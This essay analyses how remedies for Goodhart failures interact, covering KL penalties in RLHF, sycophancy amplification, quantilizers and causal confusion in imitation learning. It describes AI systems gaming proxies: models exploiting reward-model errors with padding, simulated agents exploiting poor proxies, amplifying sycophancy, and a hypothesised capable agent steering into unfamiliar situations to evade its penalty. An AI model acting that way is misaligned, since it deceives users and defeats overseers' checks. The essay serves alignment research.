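# When a remedy for one kind of Goodhart failure makes another kind worse

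## Four ways a proxy fails, and what it means for a remedy to make one worse

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, noting that a statistical regularity tends to break down when a government uses it for control. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

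Goodhart's law concerns a goal and a proxy. The goal is what somebody wants, such as pupils who understand algebra, and the proxy is a measurable stand-in, such as their exam marks. In a 2017 blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed that proxies fail through at least four different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) then gave a simple model of each in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The mechanisms call for different repairs, and a repair for one may worsen the failure caused by another.

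Their model starts with a decision-maker who can see only the proxy, M, and not the goal, G. This person sets a threshold and keeps every option whose M is above it. Optimising harder means raising the threshold.

### The mechanisms and their usual remedies

Regressional failure requires only noise. Let M = G + noise. An option with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has a large positive noise term, which makes it look better than it is. Garrabrant gives the example of height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height helps, but the best player at the time was 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not have been as good.

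Taken alone, this is a mild problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the case of a normally distributed goal with independent, normally distributed noise. The expected goal keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly; if goal and noise vary equally, it rises half as much. The paper also describes training language models against reward models, which learn to score outputs from human judgements (here, from a larger model standing in for the humans). Past a certain point the goal fell while the proxy was still rising, which independent, normally distributed noise cannot cause.

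Noise can make optimisation harmful, depending on how heavy the tails of the goal and the error are, that is, how often each takes extreme values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results showing that optimisation stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, but that as the error's tail grows heavier, more optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that maximising a proxy can drive the goal down without limit even when the error is small and averages zero at every level of the goal. In its construction, the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, so they get the highest scores.

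The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each noisy estimate toward an average, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss the Bayesian version in *Embedded Agency*. It removes the predictable disappointment but doesn't necessarily find a better option, because it adds no information. They add that the calculation is often infeasible and should be trusted only if the prior assumptions match the world.

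A high threshold also favours unusual options, which can cause extremal failure, where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, would have struggled to play basketball because he needed leg braces and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this failure can happen. The fitted relation may be too simple, such as a straight line through data from a range so narrow that the curve hardly showed. Or the relation itself may change at a boundary, so that G = M + x up to some value of M and G = M + y beyond it. A wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed has such a boundary. Weak optimisation may not reveal either problem, since the proxy can work well until the search reaches extreme enough options.

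The remedy is to stay near familiar cases by choosing an option whose proxy value is high, but not so high that the conditions under which people checked the proxy no longer hold. For language models, this means limiting how far training can move the output probabilities from those of a reference policy, which is usually an earlier model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) call such a limit the consensus recipe against over-optimisation.

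Causal failure occurs when somebody acts on a proxy that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Raising the proxy directly then leaves the goal unchanged. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that height is correlated with basketball skill, and takes up basketball. A teacher who alters the marks in the register makes a more obvious version of the same error. The remedy is causal testing, which means checking whether changing the proxy changes the goal before relying on the proxy.

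Garrabrant adds an important qualification here. Causal failure disappears when one only selects among existing cases and does not intervene. A coach who recruits tall players gets people who grew tall in the ordinary way, and among them the correlation between height and ability still holds. A coach who issues platform shoes has broken it. (Selection isn't safe in every respect. Manheim and Garrabrant warn that a selector who misunderstands the causes can still run into extra noise, or into an extremal failure.)

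In adversarial failure, someone with other aims learns the proxy and manipulates it. For example, aspiring professionals lie about their height. In Manheim and Garrabrant's subtler model, the decision-maker's proxy is M = G + X, where X is noise centred on zero. A second party wants something else, W, knows which proxy the decision-maker will use, and moves first by selecting states in which the product W × X is high. Over all states, that product has no correlation with W, because it is equally high whether both factors are large and positive or large and negative. The decision-maker then keeps only the states with high M, which tend to have high X. This selection removes most of the states with two negative factors and leaves the ones the second party wanted.

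The usual remedy for this is secrecy, and the case for it rests on Garrabrant's qualification about selection. If applicants don't know the rule, they can't act on the proxy, and whoever applies the rule is still choosing among cases as they already were. Once the rule is published, applicants start intervening. But secrecy also shuts out people who don't want to cheat. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) grants that disclosing a metric makes it easier to game, but objects that anyone who analyses a system without knowing its metrics will understand it only partly, which is a problem if they are looking for bias in the metrics. Garrabrant doubts that secrecy would hold against a superintelligent adversary.

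Another common remedy, a committee of judges, isn't specific to any single mechanism. It targets errors peculiar to one judge. If nine judges make independent errors of equal variance, the error in their average score has a ninth of that variance, but averaging does not reduce an error that all nine share. In AI, the judges are often several reward models scoring the same output, and Aouad and colleagues list such ensembles among the known mitigations for over-optimisation.

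The four categories overlap. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional failure isn't really Goodhart's law, since the proxy was imperfect to begin with and optimisation made it no worse. It also objects that "adversarial" is too broad a class and is defined in terms of agents, while the others are defined statistically. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is fundamentally a single-agent failure caused by conflicting aims or poor coordination, which defends the scheme but concedes the overlap. Gao and colleagues treat causal failure as a generalisation of regressional failure. In *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, a reader who had applied the scheme could not place the effects of personal power, because some people deceive the powerful deliberately, while others give way to them in arguments without any hostile intent. Mateusz, in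 *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, proposes a rival scheme that sorts all these failures by what the decision-maker got wrong: which things cause which, the form of the relation between them, or how the chance elements are distributed.

The overlap between categories does limited harm when we judge remedies. We need to identify a particular error and check whether it grew, which we can do even if the error fits more than one category.

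### Worse, hidden, or the same

Suppose a remedy for one failure is in place and a second failure appears. The remedy may have done any of three things to the second failure.

- It made the second failure worse if, at the same optimisation pressure, that failure costs more of the goal with the remedy than without it.
- It hid the failure if the cost is no greater but people have lost a sign by which they would have noticed it.
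- It left the failure as it was if neither the cost nor the chance of noticing has changed.

All three verdicts are comparisons with the case without the remedy. Critics of a remedy often leave that case out. They show that the remedied system still fails and conclude that the remedy is to blame. Suppose that optimising a proxy loses 10 points of the goal, 6 through noise and 4 through an extremal failure, and that a remedy cuts the loss from noise to 1. The extremal failure now accounts for 4 of the remaining 5 points, or 80 per cent of the loss, up from 40 per cent. Anyone listing the system's faults would put it first. But the remedy hasn't changed the 4 points lost to the extremal failure, so the right verdict for that failure is "left as it was".

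A remedy can make a second failure worse and still be worth having. If the extremal loss rises from 4 to 7, for example, the verdict becomes "made worse", but the total loss is 8, below the original 10.

Showing that a failure is more hidden takes a different kind of evidence, because the losses may be identical in the two cases. The comparison is between what a person watching the system could have seen in each. That usually depends on whether an outside check survives, meaning evidence about the goal that does not come from the proxy, the committee or the reference policy itself. A hidden failure may well do more harm in the long run, since nobody corrects it, but that is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

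Holding optimisation pressure equal is hard. A common measure for language models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as a trained model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference policy. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of optimising against the same kind of reward model. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the top-scoring one. The divergence is then log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is only about 10 (in natural-log units) for *n* = 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself step by step, reached a far higher divergence for a similar effect. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score than against divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that divergence should not be used to compare different methods, though it works well within one method, for instance between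 training runs with and without a penalty for leaving the reference policy.

The quality of the proxy also has to stay fixed. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the divergence budget or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. If the remedied system also had more data, the data alone could explain a difference between the two cases.

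People who trust a remedy often optimise harder. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four failures tend to appear in order as optimisation increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. Someone who has dealt with the noise and then optimises harder may therefore meet an extremal failure they would otherwise never have reached. This is a real danger of remedies, but it comes from the added optimisation pressure, so a comparison at equal pressure rightly won't count it against the remedy.

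Garrabrant's post already contains a remedy that runs into another failure, and it mixes the two effects. He imagines a person with a complicated goal that includes going to Mars. A powerful search for plans may return one that builds a superintelligence, which gets the traveller to Mars and also kills him. To keep out adversarial plans, Garrabrant suggests choosing a very simple proxy, reaching Mars as fast as possible, and optimising it very hard. Building a superintelligence probably takes longer than just explaining how to build the rocket, so the search would favour a plan that skips that step. He concedes that the fastest plan would probably involve acceleration no human could survive, and nanobots that never switch off, so extremal failure would kill the traveller instead. He had nothing better to offer, and he stresses that he isn't recommending this.

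The suggestion changes both the proxy and the pressure. Even if the pressure is held fixed, the change of proxy seems to make the extremal failure worse, because a score for speed alone gives no weight to the traveller's survival, which the complicated goal presumably included. The extra pressure then pushes the search further toward plans that disregard survival. But this is a thought experiment, and the conclusion depends on how plausible one finds the plans that Garrabrant expects such a search to produce.

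## A penalty for leaving a reference model that has a bad habit

The standard remedy for extremal failure in language models is to penalize a model for moving away from an earlier reference model. This assumes that the reference model behaves acceptably. If it has a bad habit, the penalty also makes that habit harder to train away.

The charge is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers take a model that already writes reasonable answers and ask people to compare pairs of its answers. From these comparisons they fit a reward model, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption: if answer *a* scores one point above answer *b*, people choose *a* with odds of *e* to 1, or about 73 per cent of the time. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Because people only compared answers of a familiar sort, a high score for a strange answer may mean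 very little. Training therefore maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy),

where β sets the price of leaving the reference.

### One setting, two failures

For any single prompt this problem has an exact solution. Write π(*y*) for the probability that the trained model gives answer *y*, π_ref(*y*) for the reference's probability and *r*(*y*) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is the average, over answers drawn from π, of

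*r*(*y*) − β log[π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)].

The optimum is π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)/*Z*, where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β log[π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)] + β log *Z*. If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the reference terms cancel, leaving β log *Z* minus β times the divergence of π from π\*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

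Comparing two answers removes *Z*:

log[π\*(*a*)/π\*(*b*)] = log[π_ref(*a*)/π_ref(*b*)] + [*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)]/β.

The trained model's log-odds in favour of a habit are the reference model's log-odds plus a term from the reward. If the reference's odds in favour of the habit double, so do the trained model's.

Suppose a user makes a false claim. The reference model agrees with it 90 per cent of the time and corrects it the other 10 per cent. The reward model scores the correction one point higher, which implies that people would prefer the correction 73 per cent of the time. At β = 1 the correction's weight is 0.1 × *e* = 0.27 against 0.9 for agreement, so the trained model corrects the user only 23 per cent of the time.

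The obvious response is to lower β, but suppose the reference model also gives a worthless answer, such as a page of confident padding, once in 10,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer 6 points above agreement.

| Answer | Reference | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the false claim | 90% | 0 | 74.3% | 63.0% | under 0.01% |
| Corrects it | 9.99% | 1 | 22.4% | 24.4% | 0.01% |
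| Worthless padding | 0.01% | 6 | 3.3% | 12.6% | 99.98% |

A β of about 0.31 restores the 73 per cent preference between the first two answers, but at that value the padded answer gets nearly all the probability. No value of β gives the correction more than about 24 per cent, because a high β preserves the habit and a low one lets the policy exploit the reward model's mistake.

### Preference collapse

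Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to the penalty on grounds of fairness. On questions of opinion, they want a model to reproduce the split among people. If 70 per cent prefer apples to oranges, the model should favour apples 70 per cent of the time. A KL penalty achieves this in general only if β is 1 and the reference gives all answers equal probability, which no usable language model does. Otherwise the reference's biases distort the result, even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference gives one of two answers essentially no probability, and so does the trained model, whatever people prefer. They also show that replacing KL with another measure from the same family, the *f*-divergences, does not remove the distortion.

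To see how close real models come to this extreme, Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt with the openly available language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They compared how the reference model and the reward model divided probability between the two answers. The reference model very often gave close to 100 per cent to one answer, while the reward model divided the probability much more evenly.

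This is weaker evidence about minority opinions than it looks. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long answer usually has a far lower probability than a short one, and the paper suggests length as a possible cause. A model could give a particular 200-word defence of oranges a tiny probability and still recommend oranges quite often in various wordings.

Xiao and colleagues prove that maximising reward without a penalty ends with the top-scoring answer every time, so a preference of 51 to 49 becomes 100 to 0. (A survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, calls this preference collapse, but Xiao and colleagues use the term for what happens under the penalty.) Suppose the reference picks apples 90 per cent of the time and people prefer them 73 to 27. Penalised training at β = 1 picks apples 96 per cent of the time, which is more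 lopsided than both the reference and the human split, but closer to the human split than the 100 per cent from unpenalised training.

The penalty does more damage when the reference model favours answers that the reward model scores lower. When the only possible answers are agreeing and correcting, the target for corrections is 73 per cent. Unpenalised training overshoots this target by 27 points, while penalised training at β = 1 undershoots it by 50.

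### Which model to stay close to

Since the reference model's habits persist under the penalty, the choice of reference matters. Developers often choose a small distilled model, meaning one trained on a larger model's outputs, because the later training then takes less compute. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) argues that distilling before this training is a mistake. Distillation tends to keep a model's common answers and lose its rare ones, some of which may be exactly what people want. The small model then seldom writes such an answer during training, so it is seldom rewarded for it, and any large increase in the answer's probability also incurs a large penalty.

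As Cha and Cho stress, this penalty becomes infinite as the reference probability approaches zero, but it grows slowly. By the log-odds formula, offsetting each tenfold fall in reference probability takes another 2.3β points of reward, so offsetting a millionfold fall takes only about 14β. The lack of examples is probably the bigger obstacle in practice, because an answer that the model writes once in ten million attempts may never appear in training.

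Their first experiment used points on a plane instead of language. The true distribution had eight clusters, a broad model had six, and a distilled model had four or three. The reward rose toward the centre of one chosen cluster. Training the broad model on the reward and then distilling it gave higher rewards than the reverse order across nearly all settings, and the results varied less over 20 runs. Longer training did not close the gap.

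Cha and Cho then tried language models from the SmolLM2 family, with a broad model of 360 million parameters and a distilled one of 135 million. Again, training before distilling produced higher rewards. But the reward measured how likely a text was under another small model, which they had distilled from the broad model in a way that concentrates on the broad model's most probable text. The reward therefore largely favoured text that the broad model already tended to write, so the result is weak evidence about recovering rare behaviour. The two reference models also differed in size, which could explain part of the difference in reward.

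In these runs, however, prolonged training at β = 0.7 still made the models collapse into a few near-identical high-scoring sentences, so Cha and Cho had to select earlier versions. On their account, the penalty at this single setting was strong enough to hold back good answers but too weak to prevent over-optimisation.

### Sycophancy from the base model

The habit in the worked example is a common one. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false, and it often increases during RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula for the optimum to work out when this happens. Let *p* be the share of the base model's answers that agree with the false belief. Take the average of exp(*r*/β) over the agreeing answers, and again over the correcting ones. Training changes the share of agreement by

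*p*(1 − *p*) × (average for agreeing − average for correcting)/*Z*.

In the example with two answers, the change is 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − 2.72)/1.17, or −13 points, which takes agreement from 90 to 77 per cent. If the reward model had instead favoured agreement by one point, agreement would have risen to 96 per cent. Sycophancy therefore grows when agreeing answers have a higher exponential average than corrections. With a high β, this is roughly a comparison of average rewards. With a low β, a few agreeing answers with unusually high scores can outweigh a general tendency to score corrections higher.

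Shapira and colleagues trace any such bias in the reward to the people comparing answers, who may favour agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

To measure the tilt, they added a user's mistaken view to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When they applied best-of-*n* sampling, sycophancy rose with *n* on those prompts and fell on the others.

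By keeping the model close to the base model, the penalty limits the increase in sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favours agreement. It also delays improvement on the majority of prompts, where the reward model favours correction. Shapira and colleagues did not vary the strength of the penalty, so their experiments don't show which effect is larger overall. The share of prompts where the reward model favours agreement could also differ for answers that a model writes without instructions to agree or disagree.

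### What the penalty prevents, and where it stops working

The argument for the penalty is that it limits the kind of over-optimisation Gao and colleagues observed. When Xiao and colleagues removed the reference altogether and rewarded variety instead, OPT-1.3B wrote unreadable text, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) of 2,343.56, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. The larger Llama model was much less affected, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48 under the penalty. Some of the damage may have come from the reward for variety, because there are far more meaningless strings of words than meaningful ones.

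The penalty may do little beyond limiting how far training goes. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence from the reference model, it raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to performance on the goal. In their experiments it worked much like stopping early, although they warned that the result could depend on the training settings.

The penalty also has a weakness that no choice of β removes. In the worked example, raising the mistaken reward for padding from 6 to 10 increases the padding's share at β = 1 from 3 to 65 per cent. The penalty for favouring a rare answer grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Moving 1 per cent of a model's output to an answer with a reference probability of one in a billion adds about 0.15 units of divergence. If the probability is one in a billion billion, it still adds only about 0.36.

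If the reward model's errors grow faster than this as answers get rarer, then for every β there is some answer whose mistaken reward more than covers the charge. Errors with heavy tails do exactly that. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small divergence while doing no better on the goal than the reference. The model changes only a sliver of its behaviour, so the goal hardly moves, but that sliver contains enormous errors. (Quantilizers, which choose at random among a reference's better-scoring actions, cap the increase in any action's probability and so avoid this particular loophole.)

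Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty improves performance on the goal if the errors have light tails and are independent of the goal. In the existing reward models they examined, the tails looked light. Heavy-tailed error is therefore more a reason to distrust the penalty with new kinds of reward than an explanation of its failures so far.

A different problem arises because the reference usually imitates people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference that predicts what a trusted person would do. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a sensible predictor has to give some probability to many simple courses of action, including ones the person would never take. In the worked example, a careful human expert might never write the padding. A penalty for leaving the expert's own behaviour would then exclude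 padding at every β, but the predictor gives padding a probability of one in 10,000, which is enough for a large reward to outweigh the penalty.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent could exploit this by bringing about unfamiliar situations, where reward-seeking behaviour incurs only a modest penalty. They concede that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes, but they regard their fine-tuning experiment as evidence that it is relevant in practice. They propose instead a more cautious imitator, which gives an action little probability if even one reasonably plausible account of the trusted person's behaviour would rule it out. That should deter padding, but it would presumably also make rare good answers harder to reach.

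### Do the repairs work?

The most direct repair is to correct the reference before training. If developers reduce the habit from 90 to 50 per cent and corrections rise by the same amount, then at β = 1 the trained model corrects the user 72 per cent of the time and pads only 2 per cent of the time. Both failures become less common without any change to β. But developers first have to discover the habit, which requires an outside check such as testing the reference on questions with known answers.

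Using several reference models doesn't fully remove the need for that knowledge, because it dilutes a habit peculiar to one model but leaves a shared habit intact. Averaging reward models does much the same with their errors. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) derive the exact optimum for this case in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*. In that optimum, the references' probabilities combine in a weighted geometric mean, which amounts to averaging their log-odds. If one model favours agreement by 9 to 1 and another favours correction by 9 to 1, they cancel out when weighted equally. If both favour agreement by 9 to 1, so does the combination. The combination also gives no probability to any answer that even one reference rules out, including a rare good answer that the others allow.

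Aminian and colleagues also analyse a penalty with the divergence reversed, which charges the model for abandoning what the references do. Several references then combine into an ordinary average, so an answer that any one of them covers stays available. This sounds like a remedy for lost rare answers, but it is a poor guard against reward errors. Applying their formula to the worked example at β = 1 gives the padding 83 per cent, compared with 3 per cent under the usual penalty, and the correction falls to 2 per cent. (Their paper is purely theoretical and reports no experiments with language models.)

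To repair this, Xiao and colleagues propose a matching regulariser. It replaces the penalty with a bonus of −log π(*y*), which is larger for answers the model seldom gives. The optimum is then proportional to exp(*r*(*y*)), which is the split that the reward model implies and doesn't depend on the reference model. This goes badly in the worked example, where the padding's score of 6 gives it 99 per cent of the probability.

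After OPT produced unreadable output, Xiao and colleagues switched to a conditional version, which applies the matching bonus only where the reference's probability is above a threshold and keeps the KL penalty elsewhere. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the worked example gives 72 per cent for the correction and 1 per cent for the padding. This good result depends on the threshold separating good answers from bad ones. A mistaken answer that the reference gives 2 per cent of the time would get the full benefit of its reward, while a good answer below the threshold would still face the KL penalty.

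In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the conditional version reduced the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's. The mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama at β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT at β = 0.1. But Llama's answers also grew from an average of 108 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 254, and its perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. When they lowered the threshold further, its perplexity reached 10.73. More importantly, the mismatch measures agreement with the reward model, which is itself the proxy. A model that faithfully reproduced the reward model's mistakes would score well, so the results don't establish that people would prefer the answers.

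Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than the base model. The correction lowers the reward for agreeing with false claims by just enough to bring agreement back to the base rate, and does nothing on prompts where training already reduces agreement. In the example where the reward favours agreement, it would bring the rate down from 96 to 90 per cent. The model therefore keeps the sycophancy it inherited from the base model. The correction also requires a detector of agreement with false claims, which the model could learn to exploit during training. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction in training.

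The fairest way to judge the penalty is to compare runs with and without it (β set to zero), keeping the reward model and the amount of training the same. Comparing runs at equal divergence would leave out the penalty's intended effect, which is to limit divergence. In the fairer comparison, the penalty makes an inherited habit worse wherever the reward model correctly scores a better answer higher, and it limits the harm where the reward model scores the habitual answer higher. It doesn't make the habit harder to find by checking the trained model's answers against the facts. The penalty can still be worth keeping. In the worked example with all three answers, removing it would eliminate the habit, but only because the model would then write padding every time.

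## Agents that choose only among familiar actions

The quantilizer replaces the KL penalty with a hard cap on how much more likely any action can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that trades shares. If the agent is scored only on profit, it has no reason to avoid crashing the market.

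A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which describes how likely a trusted source, such as people doing the same job, is to take each action. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top-scoring slice that makes up a fraction *q* of the base distribution, and picks at random from that slice in proportion to the base probabilities. At *q* = 1 it imitates the source, and as *q* shrinks toward zero it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action the source ever takes.

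### The bound and a common shortcut

Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the quantilizer's. The top slice has total probability *q*, so the quantilizer divides each probability in it by *q* to make them add up to 1. Actions below the cut-off get zero, and an action that straddles it gets something in between. For every action, then,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*), which is never negative, be the harm from action *a* that the proxy leaves out. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

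expected harm under *Q* ≤ (expected harm under *D*)/*q*.

With *q* = 0.1, the agent's expected harm is at most ten times that of the people in the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee scores higher on the proxy. If a method made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in the base distribution, all the harm might lie in that action, and the guarantee would fail. Within that limit, a method scores highest by giving the best-scoring actions as much probability as it can, starting with the best.

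A quantilizer works well against rare disasters but less well against common faults. If people take a disastrous action once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes it at most once in 100,000. Suppose, though, that an insurer wants an agent to decide claims. It uses its clerks' past decisions as the base and scores each decision by how quickly it closes the claim. In 2 per cent of cases the clerks rejected a claim without reading it, which was quicker than anything else they did. The quantilizer then rejects claims unread 4 per cent of the time at *q* = 0.5, 20 per cent at *q* = 0.1 and always at *q* = 0.02. If each unread rejection does 50 units of harm, the average harm per decision rises from 1 under the clerks to 10 at *q* = 0.1, which is the most the bound allows.

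So at every *q* below 1, the quantilizer rejects claims unread more often than pure imitation would. But imitation doesn't optimise at all, so the fair comparison is with an agent that maximises the proxy. If no possible action closes claims faster than rejecting them unread, the maximiser does this to every claim, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does it to one in five. The lower rate may also be harder to notice, because an insurer that rejected every claim would get complaints within days, whereas rejecting one in five might be mistaken for strictness. If the maximiser finds a faster action that no clerk would take, such as deleting claims, it never rejects one unread. The quantilizer then avoids the deletions but still rejects 20 per cent of claims unread.

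A bad habit causes less trouble if it scores badly. If the clerks sometimes left claims in a drawer for months, the quantilizer never does this once faster decisions fill the slice, whereas an agent with a KL penalty only does it less often.

The bound weakens when decisions are repeated. Suppose that two clerks check each claim independently and serious harm follows only if both reject it unread, which happens to 0.04 per cent of claims. Two quantilizers with *q* = 0.1 could both reject 4 per cent of claims unread, a hundred times as many. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Demski and Garrabrant worry that lowering *q* seems to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. In the claims example, the average speed keeps improving as *q* falls to 0.02.

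The bound is useful only if the demonstrations that form the base lose little, on average, through effects that the score omits. Carey (2019) makes this condition explicit in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Carey's blog post *When to Use Quantilization* (2019) explains that teachers may forget to score some failures, but shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. The insurer's score leaves out such mistakes.

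The bound also assumes that unscored effects are only harmful. Suppose the clerks make up for their unread rejections by phoning other claimants to explain a form. The two effects may cancel out among the clerks, but a quantilizer keeps the rejections and drops the phone calls because they are slow. Carey proves that if unscored effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

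Carey also compared quantilizers with imitation and full optimisation on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. The optimiser exploited all three proxies. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, so the robot leaned forward and fell over. In pinball, the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely. Quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring human attempts did better than the optimiser on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better on Hopper at *q* = 0.01 but somewhat worse on the other two tasks. Leaning forward was correlated with good performance among the human Hopper players, so selecting for it probably found better attempts.

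Few developers seem likely to build such an agent soon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that the agent would lose too much performance for this to be a cost-effective safety measure. But the broader idea of staying close to recorded human behaviour is in everyday use, especially in robotics.

### The brake light

The usual way to imitate people is behavioural cloning, training a model to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. Carey's quantilizers relied on it. Behavioural cloning can introduce a fault the experts never had, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine explain in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019).

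"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes two hypothetical models that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, while the other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both models predict the driver's actions accurately, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When this model drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never starts braking.

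Such a model can do very well on the recordings. If a driver brakes 100 times in an hour, recorded at ten frames a second, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the frame where the driver first presses the pedal and the one where he first lets go. That makes 200 errors in 36,000 frames, so the rule is right about 99.4 per cent of the time. But a car that followed it would never start to brake, because the light comes on only after the pedal is pressed.

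This is a causal failure, because the light is an effect of braking, not a reason to brake. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal failure and thought such errors were easy to avoid. Imitation learning seems to provide an example.

The car is only an illustration. De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. They gave some policies the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. All the policies had almost no error on expert data held back from training. When they acted for themselves, the ones with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or never caught up. In Pong, the policy with the extra information played worse even though it predicted the expert more accurately.

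De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and others in the video game GTA V. Giving the policy a record of the car's past positions reduced its error on held-out driving from 0.989 to 0.834. But the distance it drove fell from 269 to 145, and collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5. The collision counts varied widely, and the figures don't show which inputs the policy relied on.

Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, tested that directly on a simulated drone. The policy had learned from about 5.5 million frames of expert flight. On held-out frames its median error was 0.02 metres per second, yet it failed all 60 of its missions through simulated forests. Its inputs included its own last command. When Lee swapped in the last command from a different frame, the output changed by 0.85 metres per second, but swapping the camera image or the destination changed it by only 0.01. Withholding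 the last command didn't help, because the policy then copied its measured velocity instead. (This is a company preprint with one training run per method, but the swap test leaves little doubt about what this policy was doing.)

### Why the recordings cannot expose the error

*CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. A policy that looks for the cup and a policy that finds the bowl and reaches beside it will both succeed in every training case. Both also score the same on any measure of closeness to the recordings, and testing on held-out recordings doesn't help, because the bowl is in those too. Adding a quantilizer offers little protection, because it only limits harm to a multiple of the harm the cloned policy does in use, which can be large, as with a cloned driving policy that never brakes.

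Statistical tests for causes have the same problem. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much each input revealed about the expert's action. Two real causes gave 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information, and the spurious one gave 0.65. After the standard next step of conditioning on the previous state and action, all three fell below 0.03 bits, because the car's present position and speed follow exactly from its previous state and action. A standard algorithm would conclude that none of the three was a cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes more generally that recordings usually can't identify the expert's policy without further assumptions.

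Fitting the recordings better can make the confusion worse. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password, which requires it to keep track of how many buttons it has pressed. They added a second training task, predicting that number. Predictions improved on expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and the robot's success rate fell from 56 to 19 per cent. Mark and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, which cover too few of the histories a robot can encounter after a mistake.

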